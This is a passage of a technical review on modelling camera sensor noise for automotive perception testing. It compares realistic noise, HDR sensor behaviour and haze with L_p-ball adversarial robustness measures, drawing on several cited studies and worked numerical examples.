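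White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels, including their noise, by different factors. Colour correction then mixes the channels, so an error in the red reading can also change the green and blue output. Finally, the tone curve converts the sensor's linear scale into the scale of the finished picture. It brightens dark areas more than bright ones and scales the noise in each area by the same factor. Imatest, which makes image-quality tests, therefore recommends converting noise measurements back to the scale of the original scene in many cases, so that the tone curve does not affect them.

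### Why dark areas look noisier

In the Poisson-Gaussian model, noise in raw sensor data grows with brightness. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, instead modelled dark pixels as noisier than bright ones, based on what they saw in images from real cameras. Both descriptions can be correct because they refer to different stages of image processing.

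The following example is illustrative and does not describe a particular camera. A pixel has a read noise of 3 electrons, and 10,000 electrons correspond to white. The ISP does nothing except apply a gamma curve of 2.2:

- pixel value = 255 × (signal / full scale)^(1/2.2)

A small relative change in the signal produces a relative change in the pixel value that is 2.2 times smaller. The noise in the finished picture is therefore approximately:

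- noise in grey levels ≈ pixel value / (2.2 × signal-to-noise ratio)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by its standard deviation. At 100 electrons, the noise is √(100 + 3²) = 10.4 electrons and the ratio is 9.6. The pixel value is 31, so the noise is 31 / (2.2 × 9.6) ≈ 1.5 grey levels. The last two rows of the table below are for a night exposure in which the brightest part of the scene yields only 400 electrons and the camera amplifies the signal so that 400 electrons map to white. These figures do not include clipping at black and white.

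| Exposure | Signal (electrons) | Noise (electrons) | Pixel value | Noise (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 10,000 | 100 | 255 | 1.2 |
| Daylight | 100 | 10.4 | 31 | 1.5 |
| Daylight | 10 | 4.4 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Night | 400 | 20.2 | 255 | 5.9 |
| Night | 40 | 7.0 | 90 | 7.1 |

From the first row to the third, the noise in electrons falls by a factor of 23, but the tone curve becomes 43 times steeper, so the noise in the finished picture almost doubles. It also stands out more, because 2.2 grey levels are a fifth of a pixel value of 11 but less than 1% of 255. According to a lecture from the University of Rochester, random variation in the number of photons is also relatively larger in dark scenes than in bright ones.

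Read noise accounts for more of the increase in dark pixels than shot noise does. Shot noise alone would rise only from 1.2 grey levels at 10,000 electrons to 1.6 at 10 electrons, and read noise raises the total at 10 electrons to 2.2. Shot noise rises so little because the tone curve's exponent, 1/2.2, is close to 1/2. An exponent of 1/2 would exactly cancel the growth of shot noise with brightness and make it equally strong at every pixel value.

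The result also depends on the shape of the tone curve near black. The common sRGB curve has a straight section there, which limits how much it amplifies the darkest values. With this curve, the three daylight rows would have noise of 1.1, 1.7 and 1.4 grey levels, so the noise would be strongest in dark grey areas and weaker near black. Strong denoising in the shadows could even make dark areas less noisy than bright ones. Dark areas are therefore often, but not always, noisier in finished pictures, and a tester has to check this for the ISP in question.

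The night rows have much more noise because the camera collects little light. Amplification can't compensate, since it multiplies the signal and the existing noise alike. Koren's comparison covers a similar increase in sensitivity, from an exposure index of 100 to 3,200, which he uses to represent extremely low light.

A longer exposure collects more electrons but blurs moving objects. A car crossing the camera's view at 50 km/h moves 42 centimetres during a 30-millisecond exposure. It moves 7 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, so the shorter exposure gives a sharper picture, but with a sixth of the light. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026), a review of methods for combining exposures, describes this as a trade-off between sharp motion, noise, shadow detail and highlights. It recommends that future methods reduce noise and correct the exposure together, preferably on the raw image, instead of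 just brightening a dark picture.

The example also helps to judge the noise levels used in driving tests. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) added Gaussian noise to the camera images of an NVIDIA driving model. It labelled a standard deviation of 10 grey levels "Typical CMOS noise" (CMOS is the usual type of image sensor) and used 70 for severe amplification in low light. With the sensor and gamma curve above, a white area would have noise of 10 grey levels only if white corresponded to about 140 electrons. Noise of 70 grey levels would require about 7 electrons, where the approximation becomes unreliable. Other tone curves would give other values, but 10 grey levels in every part of the picture is far more noise than this camera produces in daylight, and closer to that of a poorly lit night scene without denoising.

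### Merged exposures and heat

A single ordinary exposure can't capture the full brightness range of many scenes a car meets. EMVA defines the smallest detectable signal as the one equal to its own noise, which is about 3.6 electrons for the example sensor. The sensor's dynamic range, the ratio between its largest and smallest usable signals, is therefore about 2,800 to 1, or 69 dB (20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio). According to *A 750 K Photocharge Linear Full Well*, the scene in front of an automotive camera may span more than 130 dB, or about 3 million to 1.

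High-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors cover more of this range by combining several readings of each pixel. The simplest method takes a long exposure for the shadows and then a short one for the highlights. Moving objects change position between the two, and the short exposure can miss the pulses of an LED traffic light, which switches on and off many times a second. Newer automotive sensors are therefore designed to capture most of the range in one exposure. Some have a large and a small light-sensitive area in each pixel, and some store the electrons that overflow from a full pixel in an extra capacitor. Yoo and colleagues' sensor uses both methods and reaches a dynamic range of 120 dB.

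The signal-to-noise ratio of such a sensor rises with brightness but drops wherever the camera switches from one reading to the next. In Yoo and colleagues' sensor, the large area holds about 10,000 electrons and is ten times as sensitive as the small one. Just before the large area is full, shot noise limits the ratio to 100, or 40 dB. If the camera then switches to the small area, which has collected only about 1,000 electrons, the limit falls to 32, or 30 dB. Read noise and dark current lower the ratio further. The sensor has four readings, so the ratio drops three times. Yoo and colleagues give 25 dB as the minimum at 105 °C. They calculated their signal-to-noise curves from measured properties of the sensor.

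At 25 dB, the noise is 5.6% of the signal. With the gamma curve of the earlier example, this would be about 5 grey levels at a pixel value of 200, compared with 2.3 at 32 dB. A light-coloured van could therefore look noisier than a slightly darker one beside it. Real HDR cameras compress the range more strongly, so the figures would differ.

In *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation*, Velichko and colleagues (2020) photographed a clock whose white face had the brightness at which their sensor switches readings. The face was visibly noisier at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB than at 32 dB.

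The drops in signal-to-noise ratio get deeper as the sensor heats up. Oh and colleagues' ON Semiconductor sensor has to work from −40 to +125 °C. They list its lowest signal-to-noise ratio at the main switch as 32 dB at 25 °C, 31 dB at 60 °C, 29 dB at 80 °C and 25 dB at 100 °C. The ratio falls because the part of the pixel that holds the overflowing charge leaks more current than the light-sensitive area. Above 80 °C, the differences in leakage between pixels were much larger than the random noise of the leakage current. The designers reduced these differences by a factor of about 28 by changing the manufacturing process.

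In these sensors, heat affects much brighter areas of the picture as well as the darkest parts, where ordinary dark current has most of its effect. The noise is largely a fixed pattern that stays in place while the scene moves. A tester who simulates a hot camera by adding new random noise to the shadows in each frame would miss both effects.

A single Poisson-Gaussian formula can't describe an HDR sensor, because the camera combines several readings, each with its own gain, read noise and dark current. A model needs separate parameters for each reading, as well as the rule the camera uses to combine the readings. Sensor manufacturers know this rule but may not publish it. *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation* (Koren, 2026) lists HDR sensor modelling as unfinished work.

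### The IEEE standard for automotive cameras

Automotive cameras mostly run in high dynamic range (HDR) mode, but the established noise tests were optimised for standard dynamic range (Skorka, Romanczyk and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *Evaluation of Signal and Noise Metrics of High Dynamic Range Image Sensors*, compares the older form of the photon transfer test with a version adapted to HDR.

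The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) developed a standard for automotive image quality under the project name P2020. IEEE (2025) published the 310-page document as IEEE Std 2020-2024 in March 2025. The IEEE SA, the institute's standards body, describes it as a common set of test methods that also helps carmakers and suppliers to communicate about image quality. Imatest's *IEEE 2020* lists seven groups of performance indicators:

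- flare, meaning stray light from bright sources
- validation of the geometric calibration
- noise
- dynamic range
- spatial frequency response, a measure of sharpness
- flicker
- contrast performance

The last group is closest to what a perception network needs, since a pedestrian in dark clothing may differ only slightly in brightness from the road. *IEEE-2020 Standard Testing*, from Image Engineering, another supplier of test equipment, mentions a contrast signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the contrast between two areas with the random variation in that contrast. A camera with low noise can still score badly on such a measure if flare reduces the contrast.

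The IEEE P2020 noise tests are mostly adaptations of existing ones. *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (Skorka and Romanczyk, 2022) describes how the working group adapted them for cars to allow for fisheye lenses, HDR data with 16 to 32 bits per value, a wider temperature range and near-infrared light. Skorka and Romanczyk recorded raw videos of test charts and extracted the random noise, the fixed pattern, the photon transfer curve and the signal-to-noise ratio at each brightness. These are the quantities a noise model of an HDR sensor needs. Because the recordings are raw, the results describe the camera before demosaicing, denoising and tone mapping. A tester who wants to know the noise in the network's input still has to pass the simulated raw image through the car's own ISP.

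## How does camera noise differ from an L_p ball?

Random camera noise often falls outside the L_infinity ball that researchers commonly use, yet it usually changes a network's output far less than the worst perturbation inside that ball. Camera noise also varies with brightness and can form patterns across the image, and an L_p norm describes neither property. Other camera effects, such as a small shift of the image, have such large L_p norms that any ball containing them would be too large to be useful.

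### The size of the noise

A colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6,220,800 values. Suppose each value has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, which is hardly visible. The chance that a particular value changes by more than 8 levels, or four standard deviations, is about 1 in 15,800, so about 390 values do so in each frame. The largest deviation is typically about 5.3 standard deviations, or 11 grey levels. The L_infinity distance equals this largest deviation, so the noisy frame lies outside the commonly used ball with an epsilon of 8.

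The next table repeats the calculation for other noise levels. The first two levels match bright and dark grey areas in the daylight example from the previous section, and 7 grey levels is close to the night example. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used 10 grey levels as their mildest noise. The figures are for noise before rounding and clipping, with the same noise level in every pixel.

| Standard deviation (grey levels) | Typical largest deviation | Values that change by more than 8 | Chance that the frame stays in the ball |
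|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | almost always none | 99.98% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.6 on average | 55% |
| 2 | 11 | 390 | practically zero |
| 7 | 37 | 1.6 million | practically zero |
| 10 | 53 | 2.6 million | practically zero |

The result depends on the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values, so noise of 2 grey levels stays within an epsilon of 8 in about 82% of pictures. A frame from a car's camera has far more values, so an epsilon that covers this noise on a small benchmark image doesn't cover it on the frame.

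Measured in L_2, however, the noise is smaller than a typical point in the L_infinity ball. Its length is about 2 × √6,220,800 ≈ 5,000 grey levels, whereas a point drawn uniformly at random from the ball has a length of about 11,500. Most pixel values change much less than the ball allows, but a few hundred extreme values put the frame outside it.

A proof for the ball does not cover noise that leaves the ball. With noise of 2 grey levels, practically every frame leaves it, so the proof covers practically none of them. With noise of 1.2 grey levels, about 1 frame in 6,000 leaves it. A camera recording 30 frames per second would produce such a frame about once every three and a half minutes, although the network would not necessarily err on it.

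### The direction of the noise

The effects of random noise mostly cancel out, whereas those of the worst change in an L_infinity ball all add up. A linear score shows how much difference this makes. Let each of the n pixel values have a weight of the same size w, either positive or negative:

- worst change in the ball: n × w × epsilon = 6,220,800 × 8 × w ≈ 50 million × w
- one standard deviation of the noise: √n × w × σ = 2,494 × 2 × w ≈ 5,000 × w
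- ratio: √n × epsilon / σ ≈ 10,000

The first line adds up n equal contributions. The second uses the rule that the variances of independent errors add, which gives a variance of n × w² × σ² and a standard deviation of √n × w × σ. Even the most harmful of 10,000 noisy frames would typically move the score only about four standard deviations, so random sampling has no realistic chance of finding the worst point in the ball.

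By the same arithmetic, a failed worst-case test can be very misleading if noise is the only concern. Even if the nearest error lies at an L_infinity distance of only 0.01 grey levels, the noise would have to move the score by 12.5 standard deviations to cause it, which would practically never happen.

Real networks do not weight all pixels equally. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that for L_infinity the factor √n then becomes the L_1 norm of the weights divided by their L_2 norm. If the weights are random, this factor is about 0.8 × √n, and the ratio in the example falls from 10,000 to about 8,000. If only one pixel value matters, the factor is 1, because noise in other values cannot cancel the noise in that one. A distant pedestrian may cover 20 by 50 pixels, or 3,000 values. If a score depends equally on those values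 and on no others, the ratio is about 220.

Real networks are also nonlinear, so a pixel's effect on the output can change as the perturbation grows. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) examined how much this matters at the decision boundary, the set of images at which a classifier switches from one label to another. If the boundary is nearly flat, the perturbation needed to switch the label in a random direction is about √n times as long, measured in L_2, as the shortest one that switches it. A strongly curved boundary could bend towards the original image, so that smaller random perturbations would switch the label.

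Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen patterns, rather than alter all n values freely. This attacker needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one. If m is 1% of n, the change is only ten times as long and may still be invisible. A disturbance can therefore be mostly random and still dangerous if someone selects the worst combination of patterns.

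They tested this formula on three types of image classifier and three datasets. For values of m from a quarter to a hundredth of n, the average change the classifiers needed was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The agreement is strong, but the tests did not directly cover completely random noise, for which m is 1 and the theory requires a much flatter boundary. Their curvature estimates met the theory's condition when m was about a thousandth of n.

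Franceschi and colleagues drew random noise from L_p balls and found the radius at which 1.5% of the noisy versions of an image received a different label. They did this for 200 photographs with the image classifier VGG-19, and their formula predicted the radius well for every norm they tried. They also found that most of 8,000 photographs kept their label when each pixel value was stored with about 3 bits. Three bits can encode eight values. If these are evenly spaced, rounding to them can change a pixel value by up to 18 grey levels, more than twice what an epsilon of 8 permits.

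Both teams studied image classifiers from before 2018. An object detector for cars has to find small, faint objects, for which both the number of relevant pixels and the margin of the correct answer may be small. The √n rule explains why noise is usually much less harmful than an attack, but an engineer can't use it to calculate a detector's error rate without testing that detector.

### The shape of the noise

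An L_infinity ball has the same limit for every pixel, but the strength of camera noise varies within and between images. In the daylight example, an epsilon of 8 is almost seven standard deviations of the noise in a white area and fewer than four in a nearly black one. In the night example, it is only slightly more than one. The ball is therefore too large for bright daylight areas and too small for dark night scenes.

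Franceschi and colleagues tested a simple form of brightness-dependent noise on VGG-19. They added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels and scaled it so that every image received the same total amount. Theory predicted that the noise would alter the label in 15% of trials when it was between √n/2 and 2√n times as long as the shortest change that alters the label. This was approximately correct for 30,000 photographs. Some pictures with large white areas needed even more noise, possibly because white pixels often belong to the background. The opposite could happen with a network that detects pedestrians in dark clothing, since the relevant pixels are then among the noisiest.

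Correlation between pixels can matter much more. The table below compares three kinds of noise that all have a standard deviation of 2 grey levels in each pixel. The first is independent noise. The second consists of the soft blotches that the 3 × 3 averaging filter described earlier leaves behind. The third adds one random offset to each row of the image, equal in all three colours. Their effects on two linear scores, relative to independent noise, are:

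| Noise | Score that adds up all pixel values | Score whose weights alternate in sign like a chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 |
| Soft blotches | 3 | 1/3 |
| Row offsets | 76 | 0 |

Averaging leaves the sum of the noise unchanged but reduces its strength in each pixel from 6 levels to 2. The resulting blotches therefore affect the sum three times as much as independent noise of 2 levels does. On the chessboard score, their neighbouring errors mostly cancel. A row offset shifts 5,760 values together, so it affects the sum √5,760 ≈ 76 times as much as independent noise of the same strength.

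L_infinity does not reflect these differences. With only 1,080 independent row offsets, the largest is typically about 7 grey levels, so the frame stays inside the ball of radius 8 about 93% of the time. Independent noise almost always leaves the ball, although it changes the sum of the pixel values much less. The two scores are extreme cases, and a real network will respond to some mixture of smooth and fine patterns. Simulating noise with the right strength but the wrong correlation can still give a result that is much too good or much too bad.

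### Changes that L_p norms measure badly

Many common camera effects barely alter what a person sees but produce a large L_p distance. If a white lane marking has a pixel value of 220 and the asphalt beside it has 90, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes values at the edge of the marking by 130 grey levels. A slight blur that averages each pixel with its two horizontal neighbours changes them by 43. A 10% increase in brightness raises a pixel value of 200 by 20.

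Priyadershi and Frtunikj multiplied the brightness of their driving images by 0.4 and 1.6 to imitate rapid exposure changes at a tunnel entrance or in direct sun. A pixel value of 150 becomes 60 or 240, a change of 90 levels either way.

A small L_p change can also remove something important. At night, a coat with a pixel value of 40 may appear against a road with a value of 48. Raising the coat's values by 8 levels makes it match the road while staying within the ball with an epsilon of 8. If the pedestrian's other pixels have similarly low contrast, the whole person can disappear. A test that still expects the answer "pedestrian" would then penalise the network for correctly finding no pedestrian in the altered image.

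Several published critiques make this argument about human perception. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small L_p distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. As evidence that it is not necessary, they used pictures of a dog and a horse that earlier researchers had slightly shifted or rotated. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 222 grey levels.

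For the second claim, they recruited 399 people for three online studies, one for each distance measure. Separate groups labelled the original images, ordinary adversarial examples and images altered to mislead people as well as networks. The L_0 study, which measured distance by the number of changed pixels, used images of handwritten digits. When about 4% of the pixels were altered to mislead people, they named the original digit correctly only 3% of the time. L_0 does not limit how much each pixel changes, so we can infer little from this figure about small L_infinity balls. The researchers also stress that their results do not mean the adversarial examples in earlier papers were visible.

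*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) compares two changes of equal L_2 size to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple and the other adds random noise, so L_2 size doesn't show whether a change alters the object in the image. The paper also proves that no easy substitute for L_p can remove such problems completely. A distance that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

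Some researchers have tried to approximate human judgement instead. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the L_p limit with a limit on LPIPS, a distance between two images. LPIPS compares the images' normalised activations inside a neural network, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that an attacker can often reverse the metric's result with changes that people don't notice. Even a perfect measure of similarity wouldn't show how often a camera produces a particular image, so it could not replace a noise model.

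The opinion article *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) objects that L_p norms treat all pixels alike, although edges and prominent areas matter more for recognition. It also questions whether a perturbation must be invisible, since an attacker can put up an altered traffic sign when nobody is watching, and a visible change that makes the network fail is just as serious. It proposes allowing any change that preserves the image's true label, and plotting accuracy over the whole range from faint to severe changes. This suits camera testing better than a single epsilon, but a tester still has to decide which kinds of change to include. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single, simply defined type of perturbation is probably insufficient.

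The harshest criticism comes from engineers who assess safety-critical systems. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*, a collection of technical notes on the assurance of autonomous vehicles, discuss pointwise robustness, which means that the label stays constant within a chosen distance of one image. They see no safety claim about an autonomous vehicle that this property could support. Their main reasons are:

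- A developer cannot list all future images around which the network should be robust.
- The size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary, and a different size doesn't help, since images at the same L_p distance can look completely different.
- Invisible changes represent an unusual attacker, who could achieve the same result more simply by covering a stop sign.

The notes draw on earlier work for the second and third points and do not test them on driving images. The first point is convincing, because a proof for one image does not cover images from the next street. The second is less relevant to sensor noise, because if an engineer has shown that the noise stays within the ball, it does not matter whether people find all the images in it similar. The proof then supports the narrow claim that noise will not change the network's answer for that scene. Bloomfield and colleagues are therefore right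 that pointwise robustness cannot establish the safety of a vehicle, but they go too far in denying it any role as evidence.

### Would a larger ball solve the problem?

In good light, making the ball large enough to contain the noise can work. With noise of 1.2 grey levels, increasing epsilon from 8 to 10 reduces the chance that a frame leaves the ball from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 2 billion, if the noise is Gaussian even at its extremes. Just one defective pixel that suddenly turned white would break this assumption, so the engineer would have to deal with such faults separately.

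In poor light, an L_∞ ball must be very large to contain the camera's noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 7 grey levels, epsilon has to be about 40 to contain 95% of frames and about 52 to contain all but one in a million. A typical point in a ball of radius 40 does not resemble the camera's noise, because changes drawn uniformly between −40 and 40 have a standard deviation of 23 grey levels, more than three times that of the noise.

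The ball also contains pictures with a different correct answer. Suppose a distant pedestrian has a pixel value of 60 in front of a road with a value of 95. Raising the pedestrian's 3,000 values by 35 levels produces a picture of an empty road, which is inside the ball of radius 40. A network that correctly detects the pedestrian in the first picture and passes a worst-case test around it must therefore wrongly report a pedestrian on the empty road.

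Camera noise does not create this conflict. To erase the pedestrian, all 3,000 values would have to rise by at least five standard deviations. If the noise is independent, the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^19,000. The average of the 3,000 values has a standard deviation of only 0.13 grey levels, so the 35-level difference between the pedestrian and the road remains easy to detect.

Tramèr and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that people read them as different digits, while keeping every change within an L_infinity limit, epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, an automatic method succeeded for 21% of images and manual changes for 26%. At 0.4, or 102 grey levels, the success rates were 37% and 88%.

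Tramèr and colleagues then examined a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On all the digits altered within this limit, the network agreed with people in only 60% of cases for the automatic changes and 12% for the manual ones. These figures are close to the shares of alterations that had failed to mislead people, 63% and 12%. The network and people disagreed because the network generally kept the old label, as the guarantee required, when people saw a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other image dataset then had networks that were robust to such large changes. They expect the same disagreement on more complex images once developers can train networks to be that robust.

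A large ball also makes failures hard to interpret. An attack program searches for the coordinated changes that random noise almost never produces. If it finds an error at an epsilon of 40, the engineer learns little about driving at night, unless the safety case includes a deliberate attacker. The engineer cannot tell from epsilon whether the error lies close to typical noise or thousands of standard deviations away from it.

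A larger epsilon makes proofs harder for two reasons. First, verification tools have more cases to check because more ReLUs can be either zero or positive. In the two-pixel network described earlier, the input to the first ReLU ranges from 2 to 10 for an epsilon of 2, so there is only one case. For an epsilon of 4, it ranges from −2 to 14, which adds a second case. Second, larger networks require approximate bounds, according to Huang and colleagues, and these usually become looser.

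The other reason is that the property may be false for the larger ball. Suppose the two pixels have independent Gaussian noise of 1 grey level. A ball of radius 5 contains all but about one in a million noisy pictures. But it also contains a picture with pixel values 125 and 59, for which the network's score falls from 9 to −1. The network errs there, so no verifier can prove it correct throughout the ball. Yet the noise would cause an error in fewer than one in 100 million pictures.

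## Does robustness in an L_p norm predict robustness to real disturbances?

Robustness in an L_p norm predicts robustness to fine random noise to some extent, but not to fog, haze or loss of contrast. In experiments on image classifiers, training against L_p perturbations usually reduced errors on images with pixel noise but often increased errors on images with fog. The radius of the L_p ball also matters, because training with a large radius can make a network worse at handling other disturbances.

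### Two traffic-sign classifiers in haze

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, measured L_infinity robustness and tolerance of haze on the same two small networks, called 1A and 1B. Both recognise seven German speed-limit signs in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with an accuracy of 82% and 85%. The haze model mixes every pixel value with a fixed haze colour:

- new value = (1 − h) × old value + h × haze colour

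A density h of 0 leaves the picture unchanged, and a density of 1 turns it into a single colour. For 30 images of one sign, a solver-based verifier found the smallest L_infinity change and the smallest haze density that made each network err. The paper lists six of these images, with L_infinity changes on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Image | L_infinity, 1A | L_infinity, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
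| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

For image 4, network 1B withstands a larger L_infinity change but network 1A withstands denser haze, so the two measures rank the networks differently. For image 114, the L_infinity values are equal, but 1A tolerates twice as much haze. The table shows the same reversal for image 52, but the paper's text swaps the two networks, so either the table or the text must be wrong.

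Paterson and colleagues conclude that L_infinity robustness around individual images is not enough to judge robustness to haze. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. All the values in the table are consistent with a search in steps of 1/256, or about one grey level. If so, the values 0.002, 0.006 and 0.010 are each one step apart, and the two networks' true L_infinity values for image 4 could be almost equal, while those for image 114 could differ severalfold. The haze results are much more precise relative to their size.

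The same twelve results also hint that haze tolerance rises with the L_infinity value. The average haze density that causes an error is 0.43 where the L_infinity value is 0.002, 0.67 where it is 0.006 and 0.74 where it is 0.010. Perhaps a clearly recognisable sign withstands more of any disturbance, even if the L_infinity value doesn't predict which of two similar networks copes better with haze. The results cover only six selected images, so they can't establish this.

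The two measures can disagree because haze moves a picture along a single line towards a uniform colour, whereas the nearest L_infinity error can lie in any direction. Even at the lowest density in the table, 0.225, white haze raises a black pixel by 57 grey levels, while the L_infinity errors needed at most about 3. Haze also differs from sensor noise because it lowers contrast smoothly and adds no random grain.

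The ranking of networks may differ even between two real disturbances. Paterson and colleagues tested two larger networks and found that one was more accurate at most haze densities, while the other was more accurate when they altered the contrast.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

For random noise, researchers have found a closer link. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and its standard deviation is the same however many pixels the image has. With d for the L_2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error, and σ for the standard deviation of independent Gaussian noise in each pixel value, this gives:

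- error rate in noise = Φ(−d/σ)

A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 grey levels, its nearest error is therefore at an L_2 distance of 2.33 × 2 ≈ 4.7 grey levels from the clean image. A typical noisy colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is about 5,000 grey levels away, or a thousand times farther. A network that sometimes errs in noise is therefore likely to have adversarial examples very close to the clean image.

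To apply the formula to L_infinity, the distance must first be converted to L_2. For a linear classifier, the L_infinity distance to the nearest error equals the L_2 distance divided by the L_1-to-L_2 ratio of the weights from the previous section. This ratio lies between 1 and √n, so two classifiers with the same 1% error rate could have their nearest errors at L_infinity distances of 4.7 and 0.002 grey levels. L_2 distance is therefore the better predictor of robustness to independent noise, and ranking networks by L_infinity distance is reliable only if they spread their weights over the pixels in a similar way.

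Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's linear prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise. Training with Gaussian noise mainly raised the noise level that a network tolerated, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error. Each method improved both quantities, but neither quantity can be calculated exactly from the other.

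They also use a theorem that holds for any classifier, linear or not, but applies to distances from the noisy pictures instead of the clean one. If the error rate in Gaussian noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within a distance of −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate) of an error. The theorem can also turn worst-case proofs into a noise guarantee. Suppose that, with noise of 2 grey levels, more than half of the noisy versions of a picture have no error within an L_2 distance of 12. The error rate in that noise is then at most Φ(−6), or about 1 in a billion. Confirming such a low rate by counting errors would take billions of draws.

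To show that more than half of noisy pictures have no errors within an L_2 distance of 12, the tester would need to take a large enough random sample and prove this for each picture in it. An attack that finds no errors would not be enough. An L_infinity proof with an epsilon of 12 would be, since that box contains the L_2 ball of radius 12. Few verifiers are likely to manage this for a large network.

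The guarantee is also much weaker for correlated noise, because σ has to be the standard deviation in the direction where the noise is strongest. For the row offsets from the previous section, this is about 76 × 2 = 152 grey levels. A distance of 12 is less than a tenth of that, so it guarantees practically nothing.

Robustness around the clean picture does not by itself guarantee robustness to noise. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits against L_infinity perturbations, and it apparently learned to threshold the pixel values, which removes small changes. It was more robust to small changes than a network with ordinary training, but less accurate in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 77 grey levels (78.2% compared with 96.9%).

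Ford and colleagues used the link to test several published defences that had seemed to protect ImageNet classifiers only because the attack programs could not obtain useful gradients. None of these defences improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. A simple noise test can therefore cast doubt on a claim of L_p robustness before anyone has found a stronger attack.

### Gains in noise and losses in fog

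CIFAR-10-C is a benchmark that applies artificial corruptions, each at five severities, to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues and with one that they had trained on Gaussian noise. The figures below are percentages of correct labels, averaged over the severities:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with Gaussian noise |
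|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Average of all 15 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy across the 15 corruptions, but it raised accuracy for only eight of them and lowered it for the other seven, sometimes by a lot. In the densest fog, accuracy was 44% with adversarial training and 77% with ordinary training. A developer who chose the network by its L_p score would therefore lose robustness to fog, though they would gain robustness at night if the camera noise resembled the benchmark's.

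The noise results also depended on whether the images were compressed afterwards. One ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise labelled 57% of images correctly at the strongest level of that noise. It labelled only 10% correctly on the benchmark's published files, which contain the same type of noise but also JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference. Robustness to noise in uncompressed images may therefore not carry over to a camera system that compresses its images.

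Whether adversarial training helps can depend on the choice of epsilon. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a smaller network with different L_infinity radii. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with an epsilon of 1 grey level and 73.8% with the usual epsilon of 8. Mądry and colleagues' network, also trained with an epsilon of 8, outperformed the ordinary network in Ford and colleagues' test, so the effect at this radius depends on the network and its training. Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at larger radii to a loss of accuracy on clean images, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted ones.

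Training in an L_2 ball did slightly better, at 83.4%. But training on an equal mixture of clean images and images with Gaussian noise reached 85.0% without any search for the worst case. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training barely helped, raising accuracy from 47.5% to 47.7% for L_infinity and 48.4% for L_2. On CIFAR-10-C, every method compared again lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

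*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) raised the radius further on the same kind of ImageNet subset. Each network's score is its accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of networks trained against that attack. The last column averages the scores for six other attacks: L_1 changes, elastic distortion, altered JPEG data, fog, snow and a striped texture.

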